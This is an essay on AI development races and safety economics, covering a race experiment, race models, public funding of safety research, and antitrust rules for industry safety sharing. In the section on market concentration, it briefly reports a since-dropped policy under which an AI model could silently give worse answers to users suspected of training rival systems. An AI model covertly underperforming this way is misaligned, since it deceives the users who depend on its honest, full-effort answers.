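Most of the evidence on AI races is theoretical, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with people recruited online. Participants played in pairs as companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more units of money in that round, whatever the rival did.

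The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People facing the 90% maximum and those facing 60% both chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that the 90% group would play more safely. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behavior.

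The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that participants chose Unsafe more often after their rival did. The estimates imply that a participant who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one.

The effect of falling behind was weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. The paper's title is therefore somewhat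 stronger than the evidence supports.

Choosing Safe set players back half a step and 1.4 units a round throughout the experiment, so the results don't show whether laggards would behave better if that penalty were smaller. A version in which Safe moved players 1.4 steps instead of one would better test the effect of cheaper techniques. Participants also played for only a few pounds and could harm only themselves, whereas an AI company could harm people who never joined the race.

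### The case against a few dominant developers

In race models, concentration can make AI safer. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single firm can make the risk of disaster as small as one likes, because its rivals effectively can't compete and it can focus on safety instead of performance. This result assumes that the firm has no reason to hurry except its rivals. A company might rush even without competition if it wants the profits of advanced AI sooner or its leaders are eager to see it.

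The dominant firm might also be wrong about how difficult safety is. Jensen and colleagues let firms disagree about A, the productivity of safety spending. They found that helping a firm that thought safety was difficult was safer than helping one that thought it was trivial, at least if only the winner could cause a disaster. This was reliable only when the firms disagreed strongly. If one firm was more cautious because it expected to lose more from a disaster, it was often better to help its less cautious rival, which would otherwise cut corners to keep up. A government that wanted to improve safety by choosing which firm to help would therefore need to know a great deal about the candidates.

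These models cover accidents but not what the winner does with its power. Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier and which research is allowed. The essay's example is a policy under which Anthropic could have silently given worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects more to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make this decision than to the decision itself.

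Konwinski also thinks concentration is bad for safety, because medicine, aviation and engineering became safer when outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If five outside groups each independently have a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw, there is an 83% chance that at least one will find it. This is the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, and which of the two matters more depends on what the extra groups can do. Extra groups help catch mistakes if they can examine a model and publish their findings, but every group that can release its own model is another that could make a mistake.

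More competitors don't necessarily bring more scrutiny, since racing also gives companies a reason to be secretive, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. But competition doesn't always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that legal liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

Gan describes a case in which completely closing the capability gap makes the race safer. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by working faster. In the model, they would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, and the risk would fall from 75% to 6%. The earlier result, that exactly level teams take no precautions, differs because those teams can still win by cutting corners, whereas Gan's laboratories share every advance and so have nothing to win. Real laboratories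 publish late and keep some work private, so openness would probably remove only part of the incentive to race.

### Cheaper safety without a closer race

A technique that lowers an entrant's safety costs doesn't necessarily bring the entrant closer to the leader in capability. Race models mostly link danger to a narrower gap in capability, and that gap can move in a different direction from the gap in safety costs.

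A small change to the model from Armstrong and colleagues shows how these effects interact. Suppose a new technique cuts by a fifth the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, while the leader stays 0.3 ahead and enmity stays at 0.5.

| Who can use the cheaper technique | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 40% |
| Both teams | 0.75 | 25% |
| Only the runner-up | 0.50 | 50% |
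| Only the leader | 1.00 | 0% |

The risk of disaster falls when both the leader and the runner-up get a safety technique, but not when only the runner-up gets it. The runner-up can then overtake the leader without giving up as much safety as before, so the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. By this reasoning, publishing a technique that nobody uses yet makes a disaster less likely, but publishing one that the leader already uses in private makes a disaster more likely.

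That conclusion assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. A laboratory in third place can also release a dangerous model, especially if it publishes the weights, so withholding a safety technique from it would be dangerous. Jensen and colleagues' result about weak conflicts between safety and performance is relevant here, because firms facing such conflicts are willing to use safety techniques they can afford.

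A saving of about $5 million on fixed safety work could decide whether a small company can afford to operate safely, but it would hardly affect the race at the frontier. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. If a laboratory with a $1 billion training budget saves $5 million and spends it all on capability, it has 0.5% more computing. With β at 0.5, its performance rises by 0.25%, and its chance of beating an equal rival goes from 50% to about 50.06%.

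Cheaper classifiers could affect the race more, and in the incumbent's favor. A company that spends $1 billion a year running its models with the first version of Anthropic's classifiers would save about $180 million by switching to the newer version, while an entrant with a hundredth of the traffic would save $1.8 million. If the larger company added its savings to a $1 billion training budget, its performance would rise by about 9%, and its chance of beating a previously equal rival would rise to 52%.

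The risk also depends on an entrant's position in the race. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its distance from the runner-up, so a newcomer in fifth place doesn't affect it. Most firms that benefit from free classifiers and published methods are in roughly that position, or build on a leader's model and aren't in the race at all. The danger is greater when the firm that benefits is a well-funded laboratory just behind the leader, because it can use the money it saves on safety to try to catch up.

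## Should cost-lowering safety research be funded and released as a public good?

Published methods and free tools save entrants money that each would otherwise have to spend alone, so perhaps somebody should pay for more of them. The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone can use knowledge of how to make AI safe without leaving less of it for others.
2. Companies invest too little in this knowledge, because others get much of the benefit.
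3. Releasing it lowers entrants' costs more than incumbents' costs.
4. Lower entry costs limit entrenchment, a lasting market position that rivals can't challenge even with a comparable product.
5. Governments or charities should therefore pay for safety research and release the results.

The first two premises are standard economics. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) defines a public good as something available to all that people can use without reducing its availability to others. Using knowledge never leaves less of it for others, but knowledge is available to all only once somebody releases it. A method that a few companies share among themselves is a club good, like a satellite network. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) attributes a shortage of safety research at AI companies to upfront costs and spillovers. Economics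 predicts such a shortage but not its size.

The third and fourth premises depend on facts about AI. Releasing a method that reduces fixed costs helps entrants more per request than incumbents, and most when the incumbent was already using the method privately. If the method instead makes classifiers cheaper to run, the incumbent in the worked example saves a hundred times as much money as the entrant.

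The fourth premise depends on how much of the cost of entry is spent on safety. Suppose a new frontier laboratory has fixed costs of $10 million a year for safety and $1 billion for everything else. Halving the safety costs lowers the volume it needs to break even by only 0.5%. For a developer of small models with the same safety costs but $20 million of other fixed costs, it lowers that volume by a sixth. Free safety research is therefore unlikely to bring in a new frontier competitor, but it could keep some smaller developers in business.

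For the conclusion to hold, public money must also pay for work that companies wouldn't have done themselves, and helping entrants must not make AI more dangerous. Some of the race models suggest it could.

### Would companies have paid anyway?

A company that wants to sell AI agents to banks will pay for research on how to stop the agents from deleting files. If a charity funds that research first, the company can spend its own money on something else, such as making the agents more capable. Economists call this crowding out. A 2000 review by Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole found that 11 of 33 studies reported public research money replacing private money. None of those studies concerned AI safety, but they suggest that crowding out is common but not inevitable.

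Crowding out is a stronger objection if the aim is more safety than if it is more competition. Suppose a charity spends $1 million on a method that an incumbent was about to develop at the same cost. Total safety research stays the same, and the incumbent saves $1 million. But if the incumbent would have kept its method secret, releasing the charity's version may save ten entrants the $1 million each would have spent reinventing it.

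A funder that also cares about safety can choose work that companies have little reason to do, such as research on catastrophic risks that customers don't notice. Some people worry that funding commercially useful safety research could do harm by preventing the small, visible failures that persuade companies and governments to take larger risks seriously. That seems a poor reason to leave known faults unfixed, since the failures hurt people and nobody can be sure they will stay small.

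Another way to limit crowding out is to make companies contribute. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging developers a fee based on the risk of their models and using the revenue to match what they give to safety projects. The matching rule, known as quadratic financing, sets a project's total funding at

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. If ten entrants give $10,000 each, the project gets $1 million, of which $900,000 is public money. If one incumbent gives $100,000, the project gets only that $100,000. The rule therefore favors research that many developers want, which suits small firms with common needs. It also gives an incumbent a reason to contribute through ten subsidiaries, and Trout accepts that the program would need defenses against fraud and collusion.

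### Incumbents and free research

Large AI companies are often best placed to use free research. Google, for example, built on Anthropic's published work on probes. A funder could pay for an excellent method that three large companies adopt within months but most start-ups never use.

However, a large company's gain doesn't cancel a small one's. If a free method cuts both companies' fixed costs by $5 million, the entrant needs fewer customers to break even, whatever the incumbent does with its own saving. The incumbent could lower its prices, but only by 50 cents per thousand requests. The objection is more persuasive for research on running costs, because most of those savings go to companies with heavy traffic. A funder that wants to help entrants should therefore prioritize development, testing and data, and let the high-traffic companies pay for making classifiers faster.

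### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, and human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way, later that year.

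Blomquist and colleagues call this problem safety-capability entanglement. Some safety measures advance capabilities, and others need advanced capabilities to work, so sharing safety research can also spread dangerous capabilities. Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing in part that avoiding the method would have temporarily hidden what models could do, and that developers would then have caught up quickly. Nobody can test that claim, but the method was simple enough that somebody else would probably have found it.

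Funders might sensibly support research when its likely benefit to safety is large compared with the progress in capabilities it would cause, and accept that some of these judgments will be wrong. They might also ask whether a company with no interest in safety would want the result. Such a company would have wanted training on human feedback, but would have little use for a filter that removes virology papers from training data. If funders refused everything with a commercial use, however, they would be left with the methods that companies are least willing to adopt.

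### When a warning speeds up a rival

Disclosure can have a similar effect even without useful technical information. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders to the need to secure their software, but it also revealed Anthropic's progress to competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem for two laboratories.

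If the first laboratory finds proof that its model has a dangerous capability, it decides whether to publish a warning. A warning leads defenders to act, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. The second laboratory can't tell from the warning how advanced the first is, but it knows that advanced laboratories find such dangers more often. It may therefore speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely.

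A laboratory with a valuable lead loses the most if a rival speeds up to catch it, so it issues warnings less often than other laboratories do. The rival knows this and treats a warning as only limited evidence of a valuable lead. In many cases, the rival speeds up after some warnings but not all. If it sped up after every warning, most advanced laboratories would stay silent, the remaining warnings would come mainly from laboratories not worth catching, and the rival would no longer benefit from speeding up.

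In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk on average if the rival speeds up after fewer than three-quarters of them. The results depend on how much an outside body rewards the laboratory for reporting. The last column gives the change in the overall chance of an accident, which is small because most projects produce no warning.

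| Reward for reporting (arbitrary units) | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

With no reward, voluntary warnings always reduce risk in the model, because a laboratory gives one only if it prevents more harm than the rival's chase causes. A modest reward leads to more warnings and improves safety further, but a large one makes warnings so common among advanced laboratories that the rival always speeds up. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works much better than raising the reward, because advanced laboratories can then get help without alerting the rival.

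These numbers illustrate the theory and don't come from data on real laboratories. The model also covers evidence of danger, whereas most cost-lowering safety research concerns defenses. A rival learns little from a paper on cheaper classifiers about how powerful the next AI model will be. The objection therefore supports sending reports of dangerous capabilities to defenders in confidence, but it is a weak reason to keep defenses secret.

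### Two precedents for giving safety away

Free methods can also go unused. A company may lack the staff to understand a paper, the data to apply it or a pressing reason to try. The three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959, is a good example. Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it for free.

Volvo's release of its seat belt design made the belt cheap to install. When American rules began requiring lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars in 1968, carmakers could use the design without paying royalties to a competitor. But most drivers didn't wear a belt. Surveys for the US government found that belt use was about 14% in the early 1980s, more than twenty years after the design became free. Use then rose mostly because of laws and campaigns. New York passed the first state law requiring people to buckle up in 1984, other states followed, and by 2024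 about 91% of Americans in front seats wore belts.

Let's Encrypt went further than releasing a design by running a free service. A website needs a digital certificate to encrypt its traffic and prove that visitors have reached the right site. Before 2015, site owners usually had to buy a certificate from a commercial authority, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, run by a nonprofit with donations from technology companies and charities, issues certificates for free. Its software also checks that the applicant controls the site and renews the certificate automatically, so the owner needs very little expertise.

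According to Let's Encrypt's own figures, it served 46 million websites in June 2017 with 11 full-time staff and an annual budget of $2.61 million. By February 2020, it served nearly 192 million with 13 staff and about $3.35 million, so the annual cost per site fell from about 6 cents to under 2. Over the same period, the share of page loads that were encrypted rose from 58% to 81% worldwide. Let's Encrypt wasn't solely responsible for that rise, because browsers had also begun to warn users about unencrypted pages, but it let small sites respond to those warnings without paying anyone.

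Every website needs much the same certificate, but a chatbot for chemists needs different rules from one for teenagers, and attackers keep looking for ways around both. A free safety classifier would therefore need more upkeep per user than a certificate. The precedent still suggests that a small team with steady funding to maintain a tool can reach far more firms than another paper would.

### What to pay for

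Funders can remove several different costs, and each choice helps a different group of firms.

| What to fund | Cost it removes | Who gains most | What an entrant still pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Discovering the method | Firms with research staff, including incumbents | Engineers, data, testing and running costs |
| Maintained tools | Most development and upkeep | Small firms and hosts of open-weight models | Fitting the tool to the product and running it |
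| Red-teaming data and attack reports | Part of the search for weaknesses | New laboratories with few users | Tests of its own system |
| Subsidized testing | Outside testers for each new version | New laboratories and open-weight developers | Fixing what the testers find |
| Computing credits | Computation for training, tests or screening | Firms short of cash | Staff |
| Licenses on fair terms | Developing a substitute for a private method | Firms that can't build their own | The fee and the engineering |

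For a new laboratory, subsidized testing may be the best value. The red-teaming described earlier costs $472,000, or $4.72 per thousand requests for the entrant. A public program with $5 million a year could pay for ten such exercises annually. It could also give a small supplier a test result that a bank would trust, which the supplier can't easily buy. The program would have to limit how often each firm could apply, or the incumbents would submit every new model.

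Tools suit a wider range of firms, because many small firms build on other companies' models and will never train a classifier but can install one. Charities already fund some of these tools through ROOST. The main difficulty for small firms comes later, when a tool needs updating and its grant has run out. A funder may therefore achieve more by paying for five years of maintenance than for five new tools.

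Attack reports would help entrants learn about rare attacks that only incumbents see often enough to study. But they would also help attackers, so whoever holds the reports has to decide which firms can read them. A public body could make that decision more fairly than a group of competitors.

Computing credits are easy to hand out, but they can also be wasted easily. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that laboratories pool computing power for safety work, partly to support smaller ones. Credits for testing would support smaller laboratories. But if credits covered the running cost of classifiers at 50 cents per thousand requests, the entrant could claim $50,000 a year and the incumbent $5 million, unless the program set a limit.

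Licensing gives the inventor some income, so a company may be willing to share a method it would otherwise keep secret. A fee per request would suit entrants better than a flat annual fee.

### Programs that already exist

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is one of the larger public programs. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from backers including the British and Canadian governments, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and charitable funders. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and some projects also get free computing. By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

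That sum, roughly $36 million, is useful for academic researchers but small beside what the large companies spend. At the list prices given earlier, it would pay for a year of AI agents for about 60 OpenAI researchers. Much of the program supports basic research, so it will probably take time to affect what a start-up pays for safety. The contributions from Anthropic and OpenAI also complicate the second premise. A large enough company may benefit so much from better safety research that it funds some even though its competitors can use the results.

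The Frontier Model Forum runs a smaller fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The founders and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into its AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers to study topics such as biological risks, cyberattacks and the testing of agents. Ten million dollars would cover one firm's fixed safety costs for one year in the worked example. Entrants can use any findings the researchers publish. The Forum's other main activity is sharing information about threats and weaknesses, but only among its members, and Felstead notes that the Forum has disclosed very little about how this works.

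### Antitrust law and safety sharing

American competition law may keep the large companies from sharing more. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Courts would probably allow joint safety testing, but a cautious company lawyer may still advise against it. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew guidelines that had offered some reassurance, and have not replaced them.

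Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives an example of the effect. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even in discussing how to detect distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and had not discussed how to counter it at all. The article is not neutral, because it was written by people who advised the sponsors of a bill that would change this, but it acknowledges that rivalry also discourages companies from cooperating.

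Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on July 23, 2026. The bill would create two exemptions from antitrust law. The first would let companies exchange information about certain serious risks, or assistance with them, including software, data, hardware and staff. The second would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

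The risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, major disruption of infrastructure, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for a security purpose. If they couldn't, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them. The first exemption doesn't permit price fixing, boycotts or exchanges of cost information. The bill doesn't list similar exclusions for agreements to delay, and it would keep notices of these agreements from the public. An entrant might therefore never find out that its competitors had agreed to hold back a model it was planning to build on.

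The first exemption matters much more to a company's safety costs. It could spread methods for preventing catastrophic misuse, but it leaves out methods for everyday problems such as wrong refusals or bad advice, which companies have the most commercial reason to keep private.

The political debate has mostly been about slowing AI development. In September, a week after Anthropic's chief executive asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration reacted similarly to a request for a broad exemption (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,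 call the companies' request a ruse.

The narrower proposal has more support. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google and several groups that campaign for AI safety among the bill's supporters.

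For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a group of antitrust specialists considered whether competitors should get special protection to coordinate the release of AI. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common view was that the agencies should issue guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

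Just Security replies that official opinions on particular projects often take months, and that guidance doesn't protect a company from private lawsuits or state law. It cites cybersecurity as a precedent. The agencies said in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year.

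Much of the research discussed here largely avoids antitrust problems, because publishing a method raises far fewer antitrust questions than sharing it privately with a few competitors. Companies need legal protection mainly for sharing what they can't safely publish, such as working attacks and evidence of dangerous capabilities.

### A sharing club for large firms

Large companies could widen the gap if they share safety work only with one another. According to Just Security, none of the Forum's six members is a start-up or a smaller company. The earlier learning-curve example illustrates the possible effect. With four incumbents and a 30% spillover between all firms, the entrant's costs were 16% higher than an incumbent's.

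Suppose the four incumbents, with 100 units of experience each, form a club and share all of it. Each then has 400 units, while the entrant has its own single unit plus the 30% that still leaks out of the club. The entrant's costs are now 47% higher than theirs. If the club lets only 10% leak out, the entrant's costs are about twice theirs. If the club admits the entrant, the difference disappears. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of a real club, because incumbents learn many of the same lessons. But the entrant can fall behind even if it keeps all the knowledge it had before the club formed.

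Supporters of the bill point out that its protection would cover small developers too. A start-up has less money for lawyers, so a clear rule might save it more per request than it would save Google. However, the bill would allow sharing without requiring anyone to share with a particular firm. The bill wouldn't permit boycotts, but that may not help either, since leaving a company out of a meeting isn't necessarily a boycott.

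Congress could make the exemption depend on open membership, with published criteria that a small developer can meet and fees based on revenue. It could also require members to publish defensive methods after a delay. If a method is worth $5 million a year to an entrant, a 90-day delay would impose a one-time cost of about $1.2 million. Working attacks would need to stay confidential for longer, but a small developer that protects them properly has as much reason to see them as a large developer does.

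The Forum is also a poor place to report dangerous capabilities, because its members are one another's closest rivals. In Ding's model, the confidential channel works because the rival doesn't see the report. A warning sent to every member could start the chase that the channel is supposed to prevent. A government institute could instead receive the report, remove the details that reveal how advanced the laboratory is, and send the defense to every developer that needs it, including those outside the Forum.
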